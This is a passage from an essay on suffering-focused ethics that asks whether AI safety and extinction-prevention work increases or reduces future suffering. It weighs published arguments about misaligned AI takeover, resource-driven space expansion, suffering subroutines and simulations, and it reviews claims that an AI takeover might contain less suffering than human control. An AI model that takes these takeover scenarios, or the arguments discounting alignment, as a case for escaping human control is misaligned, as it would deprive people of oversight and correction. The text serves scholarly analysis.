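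Some AI safety work does fall under this case. If someone used an AI model to design a pathogen that killed everybody, no AI would take over afterwards, so the worry applies to safeguards against such misuse just as it does to other pandemic prevention. An AI too limited to expand on its own is a less likely cause of extinction. Tomasik finds it hard to see how an AI that wasn't generally intelligent could wipe out humanity.

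Wild animals would probably outlive humanity, and the philosopher David Pearce argues that only humans or their successors could ever end the cruelties of life in the wild. This gives people who focus on suffering a reason to want humanity to survive. DiGiovanni considers it one of their best arguments for preventing extinction, but he doubts that people would intervene, since even many ethical vegans object to interfering with nature. He also supposes a one-in-a-million chance that survivors spread wildlife, or simulations of it, on the scale of a million Earths, which in expectation adds one Earth's worth of wild animals. If humanity were otherwise certain to end wild-animal suffering on Earth, that added suffering would cancel out the benefit. If it were any less certain, survival would make things worse for wild animals.

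### Catastrophes that civilization survives

Most catastrophes would probably not cause extinction. Gloor estimates that about 80–93% of large biological or nuclear catastrophes would only delay expansion. Survivors would still have domesticated crops and animals and already-mined metal, and slow growth over a long period could make up for a shortage of fossil fuels. He says he knows less about this than about the rest of his analysis and mostly defers to people who have studied it. He thinks the delay hardly matters unless it lasts for millions of years.

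So only 7–20% of these catastrophes would stop expansion for good. Gloor writes that preventing all of them would make expansion 10–20% more likely, but this follows only if such a catastrophe would otherwise be certain to happen. If its chance is 10%, preventing it raises the probability of expansion by 0.7 to 2 percentage points.

The civilization that recovers might also be worse than the present one. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, drawing on the philosopher Nick Beckstead, argue that social progress looks unusually promising now compared with most of history, but that nobody understands its causes well enough to be confident it would resume after a collapse. Scarcity or war could also push the survivors into a reckless race to build advanced AI. The AI researcher Paul Christiano is more hopeful, and thinks a successfully rebuilt civilization would recover most of Earth's altruistic potential.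 Gloor thinks things would more likely than not be worse the second time, though he isn't very confident. He also asks whether a slower path to advanced technology might spread power more evenly.

The worry would reverse if a rebuilt civilization had even modestly worse values than the present one. Suppose the present civilization would cause 100 units of suffering by expanding, and 80% of catastrophes only delay expansion. If a rebuilt civilization would cause more than 125 units, a catastrophe increases expected suffering, and people concerned only with suffering should want to prevent it. If 93% of catastrophes only delay expansion, the threshold drops to about 108 units.

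Whether a catastrophe is worth preventing on these grounds therefore depends on what kind it is. A nuclear war that kills billions but almost certainly leaves survivors could easily be worth preventing. The case for preventing the release of a pathogen designed to kill everyone is much less clear. Tomasik used to think that reducing catastrophic risks could plausibly be good by the standards of people who care only about suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote a later passage in which he is less hopeful, mainly because malicious biotechnology seemed to carry a substantial risk of extinction compared with its risk of causing only mayhem.

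Helping survivors rebuild is harder to justify. Gloor thinks an intervention that only made recovery more likely would be bad according to downside-focused views, because it would make an expansion more likely, possibly one led by people with worse values. But real projects have other effects. Developing emergency foods, for example, might mainly let survivors rebuild from a higher starting point, which could be safer than starting from very little.

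### When others expand in humanity's place

Even if every human died, space might not stay empty. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that some animals would probably survive most of these disasters, and that Earth has hundreds of millions of years left, during which a surviving species could evolve into a technological one. Extraterrestrials could also colonize the region humans would otherwise have reached.

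DiGiovanni gives a simple condition for when this makes human survival the lesser evil. Let human expansion cause *h* units of suffering. Suppose that if humans die out, others expand with probability *p* and cause *x* times as much suffering. (In the earlier formula, *p* was the probability that safety work shifts from one future to another.) Then

expected suffering if humans survive = *h*

expected suffering if humans die out = *p* × *x* × *h*

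Survival is better only if *p* × *x* × *h* is greater than *h*, which means that *x* must exceed 1/*p*.

| Probability that others expand | How many times worse their expansion must be |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | more than 10 |
| 0.3 | more than 3.3 |
| 0.9 | more than 1.1 |

The same rule applies to survivors who rebuild. If they have an 80% chance of recovering, their expansion has to be more than 1.25 times as bad as ours.

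DiGiovanni thinks the true requirement is somewhat stricter, because civilizations that arise later can reach less of the universe. A new species on Earth would presumably need millions of years to reach our level of technology, and extraterrestrials might need billions. If these latecomers reached only half of what humans would have, they would have to cause twice as much suffering in each region to compensate, so at *p* = 0.3 the requirement rises from 3.3 to 6.7.

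However, the condition assumes that humans are certain to expand if they survive. If the chance were only one half, the expected suffering from survival would halve, and so would the required *x*. At *p* = 0.1, others would then have to be more than 5 times as bad, instead of more than 10.

Whether *x* could be that large depends partly on how well a human future would go. If 1% of minds would suffer in a human civilization and 50% in an equally large alien one, the alien future contains 50 times as much suffering, and human survival is better if *p* is above 0.02. But if half the minds in the human future suffer, an alien future of the same size can contain at most twice as much suffering, even if every mind in it suffers, so human survival is better only if *p* is above 0.5. Among people who focus on suffering, the prospect of replacement should therefore matter most to those who expect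 humans to do fairly well.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect humans to do better than the alternatives because a human civilization is more likely to share our considered values, which probably depend in part on human culture and brain structure. But they expect alien civilizations to be largely indifferent to what we care about, and so to produce less of both the good and the bad. If the alien civilization in the first example had only a tenth as many minds, its suffering would be 5 times the human total instead of 50. Several readers of a draft of their essay objected that their own considered values wouldn't depend on anything specifically human.

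The evidence about humans is mixed. DiGiovanni notes that people have extended moral concern from their own tribe to other humans and partly to animals. But they have also built factory farms and committed genocide, and they are unusually prone to planned aggression for a primate. Other technological species probably have concern for others too if it grew out of cooperation and rational reflection, but they may not if it depends on accidents of culture. The relevant comparison is with civilizations that expand, and those most determined to multiply life may expand the furthest. That would make *x* larger than a comparison with the average civilization suggests.

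### Tomasik's calculation

Humanity's advantage over extraterrestrials can shrink quickly if extraterrestrials might not come. Tomasik supposes for the sake of argument that expansion guided by human values would cause 0.5 units of suffering and expansion by extraterrestrials would cause 1 unit. Human expansion is then better only if the probability that extraterrestrials would otherwise come is above 0.5. This is DiGiovanni's condition with *x* = 2.

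But human values may not control an expansion that starts on Earth. Competition could favor ruthless successors, or an AI with arbitrary goals could take charge. Tomasik assumes that expansion under such forces would be as bad as expansion by extraterrestrials, and gives them a 50% chance of winning control. The expected suffering from an Earth-based expansion becomes

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

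and the required probability of alien expansion rises from 0.5 to 0.75. He thinks a 50% chance of losing control may be too low, considering how often new powers have taken over on Earth. At 80%, the required probability would be 0.9.

In another version, extraterrestrials are as likely as humans to build a rogue AI, which can cause more or less suffering than ordinary extraterrestrials do. If the AI causes no suffering, the required probability falls back to 0.5. If it causes 3 units, the required probability rises to 0.875. A worse AI accounts for more of the expected suffering in both futures, so it matters less that humans are kinder than extraterrestrials when they stay in control.

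Tomasik found it hard to defend a probability above 75% that extraterrestrials would come if humans didn't expand, although he mentioned an argument for a high figure. He also questioned whether humans would be the better colonists, because he thought the minds humans simulated would be more likely to feel something. His numbers are only illustrative, but they show that even being twice as good as the alternative may not be enough.

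### How likely others are to expand

Finding intelligent aliens would not settle the value of *p*, because they might never expand. The model of expanding civilizations in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (Olson and Ord, 2021) multiplies the rate at which civilizations reach humanity's stage by the probability that such a civilization expands. Some may die out, and others may give up advanced technology. If only one in a million expands, there could be a great many civilizations like ours in the universe, and most of the territory humanity could have settled would still be empty.

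A much higher estimate of *p* comes from the "grabby aliens" model in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), by Robin Hanson and colleagues. In the model, grabby civilizations expand at a common speed, visibly change the regions they control, and last until another grabby civilization displaces them. The model is meant to explain why humans appeared so early in the history of the universe. If grabby civilizations will soon fill all of space, other species can arise independently only before they arrive, so we should expect an early date. By the time an average grabby civilization begins, others already control between a third and a half of the universe. Nobody has seen such regions, so Hanson and colleagues infer that grabby civilizations, if they exist, expand so fast that their light gives little warning before they arrive.

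If this model is right, others would eventually take nearly all the space that humans left unused. That puts *p* close to 1, and human survival would reduce suffering if humans were even slightly better than their replacements. But the model explains humanity's early arrival by assuming the kind of expansion whose probability is in question. If the origin of intelligent life is extraordinarily rare, that would also explain the empty sky, and *p* would be very small.

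The lack of visible alien activity is weaker evidence against expansion if expansion is hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) makes this case for machine industries that spread without lighting up whole galaxies. The lack of visible activity still suggests that conspicuous "Type III" civilizations, which use energy on the scale of a galaxy, are rare or absent, but it doesn't rule out quiet ones. Quiet machines would matter for *p*, but how bad they would be depends on whether they create minds that suffer, which astronomers can't infer from how faint the machines are.

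Estimates also depend on anthropic reasoning, which is about what we can infer from our own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, our existence is evidence for theories that predict more observers in our position, which tends to favor a universe with many civilizations. Under the self-sampling assumption, we reason as if we were randomly selected from the observers who actually exist, so a theory isn't more likely merely because it predicts more of them. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* applies both assumptions, along with an approach based on decision theory. Olson and Ord use self-indication, while Hanson and colleagues implicitly use self-sampling. Philosophers haven't settled which is correct, so better astronomical data alone won't produce an agreed value for *p*.

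DiGiovanni calls the value of *p* an open question, and a very wide range seems defensible. Someone who gives equal credence to a rare-life theory with *p* = 0.05 and a grabby theory with *p* = 0.95 has an overall *p* of 0.5. Others would then have to be more than twice as bad as humans for human survival to reduce expected suffering. In Tomasik's example, they are exactly twice as bad if human values stay in control, and only 1.33 times as bad once he includes the possibility that they don't. Survival would increase expected suffering in that example, but a moderately more favorable view of humanity would reverse the result.

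### Whether preventing extinction is roughly neutral

Replacement is only part of Brauner and Grosse-Holz's case. They argue that for someone pessimistic about human expansion, the possibility of replacement makes preventing extinction less bad than it first seemed, but not necessarily good. To test their case against the strongest opposition, they imagine someone who gives suffering very high priority, doesn't expect further reflection to change their values, and often wants the opposite of what most people would want after reflection. They think targeted work against non-AI extinction risks is "somewhat unexciting or neutral" even for this person, though they are highly uncertain.

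Brauner and Grosse-Holz's main reason is that work to prevent extinction also prevents lesser catastrophes that could damage human values or set off an arms race. They roughly estimate that the long-term benefit of preventing these catastrophes is half that of preventing extinction itself. Arms control and joint disease monitoring can also make countries less suspicious of each other, which would help them avoid dangerous conflicts over technology. Future people might also decide not to colonize space if they discovered that doing so would be bad. Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider this benefit small, because people careful enough to stop for moral reasons would probably have expanded fairly humanely anyway.

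They also suggest that humans might relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere, which Pearce calls "cosmic rescue missions". They guess that there is a 20% chance that the universe is already full of things people would care about on reflection, and that if it is, future people would spend a quarter of their altruistic resources on making existing bad things better. The expected share is therefore about 5% of those resources. They suppose that people spend 40 times as much on altruistic aims as on directly opposed ones, so the amount spent on creating new suffering would equal about 2.5% of altruistic spending. Relief would be about twice as large as harm. They call these inputs "wild guesses" and the result an upper bound, since people might run out of existing suffering to relieve.

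DiGiovanni accepts the other guesses but thinks the ratio of altruistic to opposed spending should be at most 10 to 1. He argues that civilizations that spread widely will tend to favor creating life, and that some of their attempts to help could multiply beings who suffer. At 10 to 1, harm rises to 10% and relief falls to about 4.5%, which reverses the conclusion. The break-even ratio is roughly 20 to 1. A larger problem is that the estimate counts only suffering that people create in pursuit of opposed values, not suffering that is a side effect of something else. Elsewhere in their essay, Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that side effects include some of the most discussed ways a future in space could go terribly wrong.

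DiGiovanni agrees that preventing catastrophes can make the world more cooperative, but says this doesn't settle what suffering-focused people should work on. The projects most likely to prevent vast suffering also promote cooperation, he argues, and anyone who mainly wants more cooperation could promote it directly. He also objects to the argument that work on extinction is justified because lesser catastrophes are more likely, since the projects that best prevent extinction may not be the best at preventing those catastrophes. Still, he thinks preventing the catastrophes that would most damage international cooperation is potentially promising. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think people who give very high priority to preventing bad outcomes would probably do better to improve the future without making extinction their main concern.

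## If a misaligned AI takes over and expands

A pandemic that killed everyone might leave nothing on Earth capable of space travel, but a misaligned AI that killed or disempowered everyone would still exist, along with whatever technology it used to take over. The effect of safety work on future suffering then depends on what the AI would do with the galaxies that people could have settled.

### Why an AI would spread

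Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible, the standard example of a goal nobody would choose. It needs metal for the paperclips, energy for the factories and computers to plan the work. The rest of the galaxy has far more metal and energy than Earth, so the AI has a reason to send out probes even if it has no interest in space. An AI that wanted to prove as many theorems as possible would need the same energy to run more computers. One that wanted to preserve a single monument forever might spread to catch threats to it early. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would share intermediate aims, including gathering resources and protecting themselves. Gloor thinks an AI that kept following this logic would eventually colonize space.

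The argument doesn't require the AI to have ambitions in any human sense. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, imagines a time machine that takes a random series of actions and then checks the result. If the universe hasn't filled with paperclips, the machine resets time and tries again with another random series. The machine never plans or learns, but the only history it keeps is one in which something builds self-copying probes, defends them and turns galaxies into paperclips. Expansion follows from how strongly a process selects for that outcome.

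Expansion does require an open-ended goal. An AI that wanted exactly a million paperclips would have little reason to settle a second galaxy, and one that cared only about the next hour wouldn't start a project lasting millions of years. The AI must also be capable enough to run an industrial economy without people. A reader of one essay on this subject gives the example of a language model connected to a nuclear command system, which could kill billions of people but couldn't take over afterward.

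It is less clear whether there has to be a single AI with a single goal. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (first written in 2014, last updated in 2019), Tomasik calls the paperclip maximizer "almost certainly too simplistic". He expects a gradual takeover in which machines become trading partners, put people out of business, gain political influence and end up in control. He compares the result to the world economy, which already increases output in ways no individual chose. Such a future would probably involve expansion too, since systems that gather more resources tend to outgrow those that don't. An AI's goals might also drift as it built more powerful successors, but the successors would have the same reasons to expand.

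A misaligned AI might expand without creating more minds. For example, an AI whose goal was to minimize cancer might spread only to stop cancer from arising elsewhere, which it could do by leaving nothing alive. Tomasik guesses that such "minimizers" are less common than AIs that maximize something, though he doesn't know by how much.

### When the successor is already here

If others might expand in humanity's place after it dies out, human survival reduces expected suffering only if their expansion would be more than 1/*p* times as bad as humanity's, where *p* is the probability that they expand. For aliens or a new species on Earth, almost any value of *p* is defensible. A misaligned AI that has taken over already exists, so if it has an open-ended goal and the ability to pursue it, *p* could easily be 0.95. The threshold would then be only about 1.05 times as bad. The AI would also start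 from the same place as humanity at about the same time, so the comparison needs no adjustment for a later start that would limit how much of the universe it could reach.

The central reply to the worry about safety work succeeds if the AI's expansion would cause even slightly more suffering than humanity's. If it would cause half as much, preventing the takeover would increase total suffering.

The requirement is easier to meet if humans might keep control without expanding. If *q* is the probability that they do expand, keeping control leads to less expected suffering when *x*, the ratio of suffering from AI expansion to suffering from human expansion, is greater than *q*/*p*.

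| Probability that people expand (*q*) | Probability that the AI expands (*p*) | How bad AI expansion must be relative to human expansion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | more than 1.05 times |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | more than 0.84 times |
| 0.95 | 0.7 | more than 1.36 times |

In the second row, preventing the takeover could reduce expected suffering even if the AI's expansion were somewhat milder than humanity's, because people disagree about colonizing space and might hold back, while an AI with a goal like making paperclips has no such disagreement. The third row fits the view that AI takeovers often go wrong, with the AI destroying civilization and then breaking down.

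This condition leaves out anyone else who might fill the space that people left. Soares thinks this matters a great deal if people somehow never built superintelligent AI. He roughly guesses that they would have a 20% chance of keeping control of their part of the universe, a 50% chance of losing it to aliens, and a 30% chance of losing it to an AI that aliens had built. On his numbers, a cautious humanity that didn't expand into space probably wouldn't leave its region empty, so *q* has to include the suffering that its conquerors would cause.

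### How an indifferent AI could cause suffering

Although most misaligned AIs would have no reason to want suffering, Gloor worries that they would accept any amount of it in exchange for the slightest progress towards their goals, because they would also have no reason to avoid it.

The most obvious possible source of suffering is the AI's workforce. An AI spread over many planets would need machines to build factories, mine, make repairs and deal with surprises. Tomasik thinks that robots that get around and avoid danger in roughly the same ways as animals would plausibly feel something like stress or fear. They wouldn't be selfish as animals are, and their designers might switch off physical pain when a robot had to sacrifice itself. But an intelligent robot could still be distressed at failing in its task, even if it felt no physical pain.

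This assumes that a machine with the functional equivalent of fear also feels it. It also assumes that fear is a good way to control a robot, which is less obvious. A mind that can foresee the consequences of damage may not need pain to be careful, and people working hard towards a goal mostly try to avoid pain rather than use it as motivation. Stress seems harder to do without, since even a very capable mind has to decide what needs attention first, but a designer could presumably rank a robot's priorities without making it suffer.

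The AI's own software might also contain what researchers call suffering subroutines, which are parts of a larger program that can themselves suffer. A common example is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions, receives a score for each, and adjusts itself to score better. If a low score works enough like pain does in a brain, a civilization that ran trillions of these programs could contain a great deal of suffering even if no sufferer were visible.

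Sotala and Gloor support this with an argument from evolution. Something like pain occurs in many kinds of animals, which suggests that it may be the simplest way to steer behavior. An AI designing subordinate minds might arrive at the same solution. Humans also evolved empathy, which limits how much suffering they will tolerate in others, but an AI that ruled alone would not need to get along with anyone, so it might never acquire empathy. However, evolution could work only with nerves and small inherited changes. An AI that can design a mind from scratch has many more options, so pain in animals is fairly weak evidence about what it would build.

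The number of suffering subroutines would depend heavily on how simple a mind can be and still suffer. If any program that learns from penalties can suffer, almost every large AI system would contain them, but if suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, as the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed, they could be rare. Nobody knows which view is right, and the numbers they imply could easily differ by a factor of a trillion.

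Simulations are a more worrying source of suffering in one respect, because the simulated beings could closely resemble humans and animals. Bostrom describes an AI that studies psychology by simulating people in enough detail to make them conscious, then deletes them afterwards. An AI might also simulate the evolution of life to estimate how common aliens are and what they are like. In a conflict, it might simulate enormous numbers of possible battles before choosing a move. Tomasik points out that today's strategy games already do this with crude models, and that a detailed simulation of a war would matter far more morally.

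An exact simulation of the history of life on Earth would repeat all its suffering, including that of every animal that starved or was eaten. A thousand such simulations would contain a thousand times as much, enough to count as an s-risk. But exact simulation takes enormous computing power. Tomasik notes that supercomputers need huge numbers of atoms to work out how one protein folds, and take astronomically longer than the protein does. He doubts that a computer smaller than a planet could simulate that planet's physics exactly. If he is right, an AI with billions of planets could exactly simulate at most billions of worlds, and it would probably use approximations that need less computing power.

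Whether an approximation contains anyone who can suffer depends on what it leaves out. Ecologists already model populations with a few equations that track the number of animals without simulating any of them. The danger comes from questions that nobody can answer without modeling individual minds. Tomasik thinks there may be many of these, because the only way to learn what some complex systems will do is to run them step by step. If so, an AI trying to understand brains or ecosystems would have to create something very close to real ones.

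The AI could also experiment on real creatures. If it had destroyed the biosphere, it might keep specimens, and if it wanted to know which kinds of mind are possible, it might build and test vast numbers of them. Nobody would require it to use anesthetic. Unlike the other sources of suffering, experiments on living animals would cause suffering even if computers can't feel anything, though on a far smaller scale.

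Competition between AIs could increase several of these at once. Gloor thinks sentient subroutines may be especially likely if no single AI wins control, because each AI would have to model its rivals continually and react under time pressure, conditions that plausibly favor sentience. An AI without rivals could use slower, simpler processes.

### Why an AI's future might contain few minds

A working paperclip factory may not need intelligent workers. Tomasik suggests that the best design might be a fixed process in which simple parts interact in rigid ways, with no predators, no hunger and few accidents, and that a few intelligent robots could supervise it. The philosopher Susan Schneider argues that a superintelligent AI might eliminate consciousness altogether. In people, consciousness is associated with learning new tasks that require slow, focused attention, and a system that had already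 mastered everything might do its work the way an experienced driver handles a familiar road. Tomasik is sympathetic to the general idea but doubts part of her reasoning, because searching a vast database might resemble the way a conscious brain draws on its different regions.

A paperclip also lasts without further computation once it is made, whereas a civilization that values happiness or adventure has to keep running the minds that enjoy them. So an AI with a simple physical goal could control as much territory as humanity with far fewer minds in it.

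Suppose the AI runs 2.5 × 10^27 minds in a galaxy, a billionth as many as people could, and one in ten suffers severely. That makes 2.5 × 10^26 sufferers. If people filled the same galaxy to capacity and only one mind in a million suffered severely, there would be 2.5 × 10^30 sufferers, ten thousand times as many. Within about 400 years, the AI's galaxy would still produce more suffering than the generous estimate for Earth's entire history, so it would be an s-risk. But someone who wanted less suffering should prefer it to the galaxy filled with people.

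The AI's future can be worse only if its higher rate of suffering makes up for its smaller population. If 1% of minds suffer in the human future, an AI future needs at least 1% as many minds to contain as many sufferers, even if every one of its minds is in agony. (Its sufferers could also be worse off individually, which would lower the requirement.)

Soares gives a different reason to expect few minds. He thinks the feeling that "somebody is home" is a fairly accidental product of human evolutionary history and that powerful intelligence doesn't require it. He puts the chance that many advanced alien species are sentient at only about 25–33%, assuming his models contain no huge mistakes, and he gives roughly a one-in-four chance that they contain some. He expects AI systems built by something like current methods to resemble human minds even less than aliens do, and he expects that by default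 they would turn the universe into a wasteland with nothing of value.

Soares regards a universe without conscious beings as a catastrophe and a reason to work on alignment. Someone who cares only about suffering could draw the opposite conclusion, since such a universe would also contain no suffering. The worry that preventing an AI takeover would make the future worse is therefore stronger the more completely the takeover would destroy what people value in the future.

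Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who thinks unaligned AI could be morally valuable, rejects the claim that consciousness is rare. He points out that humans and octopuses both appear to be conscious, though their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If evolution produced consciousness at least twice in such different nervous systems, consciousness probably isn't a fluke. He adds that leading theories explain consciousness by kinds of information processing that sophisticated machines would probably also perform.

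The octopus is good evidence that animals under similar pressures tend to become conscious. It is weaker evidence about AI, because octopuses and humans both had to find food, avoid injury and survive on limited energy. An AI that builds bodies for work in unpredictable places would put them under some of those pressures, but much of its software would face none of them. Still, Soares's time machine example shows only that optimization without consciousness is possible in principle. He says nobody could build such a machine, and a real AI has to reach its goals by modeling the world and planning, which is closer to what conscious animals do.

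### Tomasik's comparison with human control

In his 2014 essay, Tomasik gave numbers for how much suffering to expect from a typical uncontrolled AI and from an AI that follows human values. The numbers are in arbitrary units, and he calls them "made-up estimates".

| Source of suffering | Uncontrolled AI | AI with human values |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering subroutines | 20 | 30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | 80 | 60 |
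| Bizarre or extreme projects | 10 | no entry |
| Wild animals that environmentalists preserve | no entry | 0.2 |
| Simulations of nature for environmentalists | no entry | 3 |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | no entry | 100 |
| Sadists with access to computing power | no entry | 15 |
| Unforeseen ways to create more universe or computation | 100 | 70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | no entry | −50 |
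| Sum | 210 | 228.2 |

Tomasik doesn't add up the columns. The sums put the uncontrolled AI slightly ahead, with about 8% less suffering, so that *x* is 0.92.

Human empathy lowers some entries. Tomasik expects people to run gentler experiments, since they already try somewhat to spare laboratory animals, and he thinks some would object to recreating past atrocities in new parts of the universe. But he gives people the higher figure for subroutines, because human values are more complicated than paperclips and need more computation. The largest human entry covers worlds that people would create because they like them. Most of these might be pleasant, but some could include violent games with conscious monsters, or details that nobody thinks about, such as spiders eating insects on the ceiling at a simulated party.

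The result depends on that entry. If it were 80 instead of 100, the human future would have slightly less suffering. If Tomasik had left out the possibility of creating more universe, which depends on undiscovered physics, the totals would be 110 for the uncontrolled AI and 158.2 for the human one, a much larger gap. He also considers an AI whose goal is to minimize something and which would therefore shrink the universe if it could. He guesses that this would turn its entry of 100 into a benefit of 50, reducing its total to 60.

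Tomasik says the analysis has "huge error bars" and may omit whatever matters most. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, he also writes that some paperclip maximizers might cause significantly more suffering than a human-friendly AI, because they would be less humane, while others might cause less.

A difference of 8% between invented numbers is no reason to favor an AI takeover. Even someone who accepts every entry would still need to consider how likely people and the AI each are to expand. At *x* = 0.92, preventing a takeover increases expected suffering if they are equally likely to expand. If the chances are 0.8 for people and 0.95 for the AI, preventing it reduces expected suffering, because *x* then has to exceed only 0.84. The estimates are more useful for identifying points of disagreement. They show that someone who expects the human future to contain less suffering has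 to believe that empathy and deliberate relief would outweigh people's greater desire to create minds.

### Whether people would be kinder

Gloor believes something close to this. He thinks an AI with compassionate goals would prevent most of the suffering that an indifferent one would cause, because it would be willing to give up some efficiency. It might run fewer simulations or make them less detailed, and build robots that work slightly less well but are happy most of the time.

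This argument is stronger than it may look, because people with only a little concern for suffering could still prevent far more of it than an indifferent AI would. Suppose a robot that never feels distress uses 1% more energy than one that often does. An indifferent AI would always build the robot that feels distress. A civilization that gave the robots' welfare even a small weight would accept the extra energy use, and could prevent nearly all the suffering from this source while giving up little else it wanted.

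But the argument concerns compassionate AI, and aligned AI is compassionate only if the people it serves are. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* lists both misaligned AI and AI aligned with flawed values as sources of large-scale suffering, and emphasizes AI aligned with flawed values. It argues that aligning powerful AI with society's present values could lock in present moral failures. Factory farming is an uncomfortable precedent for the robot example. Almost all shoppers have some empathy for animals and could reduce a great deal of suffering by paying somewhat more for food, but most don't. Suffering inside a computer program would be even easier to ignore than the suffering of farmed animals.

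Gloor acknowledges several ways alignment could lead to more suffering, for example if people overlook minds very different from their own. Overall, he judges alignment work done without special attention to the worst outcomes to be roughly neutral or slightly positive for downside-focused views. He thinks it is strongly positive when the people doing it take care to avoid those outcomes.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz hold that, on nearly all moral views, expansion guided by people is preferable to expansion guided by a misaligned AI. This is easier to accept for people who value happiness, knowledge or beauty, which a misaligned AI would probably produce less of, than for someone who counts only suffering. If an indifferent AI would create less of both the good and the bad, as Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect of aliens, its future could be worse by most people's standards and still contain less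 suffering. Their claim would then hold for someone who counts only suffering only if deliberate human efforts to relieve suffering were large enough to make up the difference.

### Barnett's case that alignment may not matter much

Barnett argued in 2024 that the total view gives no clear reason to prevent an AI takeover, although people who hold it usually assume that it does. The total view counts welfare equally whoever has it. So if AI systems have preferences or feelings, it matters how well their lives go, but it doesn't matter in itself whether their preferences match those of humans. A person who wants a luxury watch and an AI that wants a paperclip may both get satisfaction from something that looks pointless to everybody else.

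Alignment would still matter on the total view if it made the future contain more conscious minds. Barnett considers two ways this could happen. First, aligned AIs might be more likely to be conscious, but he sees little reason to think so, since developers would train aligned and unaligned systems on much the same human data. Second, aligned AIs might create more conscious beings because some humans want this. But few people are committed to the total view, and Barnett expects most to spend their wealth on themselves and their families. Many would also protect nature from development, even if the land could be used for data centers full of happy minds. He concludes that the value of alignment work is unclear on the total view and may be close to zero, though he thinks it is clearly valuable to anyone who cares about people alive today or about preserving the human species.

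Part of Barnett's argument applies directly to suffering-focused ethics, although he isn't writing about it. He expects economic efficiency to determine how many conscious AIs exist in either future. If conscious workers are the most efficient way to produce what people want, they are probably also the most efficient way to produce what an unaligned AI wants. The suffering of those workers would then be similar in both futures, *x* would be close to 1, and the effect of safety work would depend mostly on whether people or the AI were more likely to expand.

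Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that a computer designed to produce as much happiness as possible could generate vastly more of it than the same computer would as a by-product of other work. He therefore thinks the value of a future depends mainly on how much of it goes to people or AIs who are trying to create good lives, and he expects humans who reflect carefully to come closer to his own values than AIs would. Barnett replied that an AI that used its computers to give itself intense pleasure would add as much value as one that created the same pleasure for another being.

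Greenblatt's objection is strong for happiness but weaker for suffering, because many people want to create happy lives and very few want to create miserable ones. Suffering that nobody inflicts on purpose is a side effect of farming, labor, research or entertainment, and Barnett thinks both futures would have such side effects.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, made a related objection using a model in which an agent could form a million possible values from human moral concepts. Humanity holds a random thousand of them, including Shah's. An aligned AI would give his values a weight of one in a thousand. A misaligned AI would draw its own random set, so the expected weight of his values would be one in a million. In this model, people should expect more of whatever they care about from an AI aligned with the population they belong to.

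The model applies equally to someone who cares about suffering. If one human value in a thousand is a concern for all suffering minds, that concern gets a thousand times more influence in a human future than in the misaligned AI's. And if avoiding suffering often takes few resources, a thousandth of the total might prevent a good deal of it. But the model treats values as independent, and the other 999 may include some that lead people to create beings that suffer. Shah's reasoning shows that a human future would contain more effort to reduce suffering, but it doesn't settle whether there would be less suffering.

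Barnett answered that Shah's argument should make people nearly as worried about their grandchildren, since each generation also forms new values. The total view barely existed 500 years ago. Shah replied that he shares much more background with future humans than with an unaligned AI. This seems right for most of human morality, but concern for minds very unlike humans is recent and held by a minority, so there is less reason to expect it to survive under either future humans or an unaligned AI.

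### Christiano on good successors

In 2018, Christiano asked a similar question about which unaligned AIs people should be willing to hand the universe to. He calls an AI a "good successor" if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction has a value of zero, the AI's future must be worth at least 90% as much as the aligned one. But he guessed that unaligned AI in general, if it succeeded on its own terms, might recover only about 25% of the value that people lose by failing at alignment, though he could imagine revising this to zero or to more than 90%.

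Christiano warns against confusing an AI that deserves kindness with an AI whose choices would be good. People who picture AIs as humanity's children imagine them spreading through space and making strange new art. He thinks it would be just as accurate to picture an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and maximizing something like profit. The company's software might be conscious, and it would then be wrong to mistreat it, but that is no reason to let it run the universe.

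Some unaligned AIs might still pass Christiano's test. He describes a deliberately far-fetched plan in which people simulate the evolution of another civilization, check whether it would treat others well, and hand it control if it would. Its members would be unaligned in the sense that nobody had given them human goals, but they would have evolved much as humans did, so he sees little reason to think their future would be worth much less. He still prefers aligned AI, because people who keep control can think longer and hand it over later.

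Such a plan would be a bad option for someone focused on suffering. Rerunning evolution would create an enormous number of suffering animals, and the resulting civilization would probably be as eager as humanity to fill space with minds. One of the two researchers who wrote the 2017 paper on s-risks told Christiano that he would be content with an unaligned AI as long as it didn't create much more suffering. An AI that made paperclips in mindless factories could meet that standard but fail Christiano's, and the reverse could be true of a joyful alien civilization with a small, miserable underclass.

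## If humans keep control and expand

In this scenario, alignment succeeds, people stay in charge, and they use the resulting technology to settle other star systems. The suffering in this future is *H* in the formula *p* × (*H* − *M*), so its size largely determines whether safety work does harm.

### What an aligned AI would do for animals

An aligned AI pursues the goals its makers or users intend, so it protects animals only as far as those people want it to. If a poultry company asked one to cut the cost of a kilogram of chicken, it might recommend faster-growing birds and more of them per shed. The managers might be fond of animals but not mention them in the request. The AI would have made no mistake by their standards, even if the birds' lives got worse.

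Developers currently aim at something close to this, training systems to carry out users' requests well and to refuse some harmful ones. Training an AI to promote human values in general would be a different project, with less commercial demand and no agreement about whose values to use. A more ambitious project would align AI with the values people would hold after long and careful thought. That might protect beings most people now ignore, but only if that thought leads people to care about them.

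Making the AI more intelligent may not help, though some people expect a sufficiently advanced mind to discover the moral truth and act on it. Tomasik doubts that there is a moral truth to discover, and he thinks an AI that knew it might not care, just as many brilliant people know how farm animals suffer and still eat meat.

### What the 70% estimate rests on

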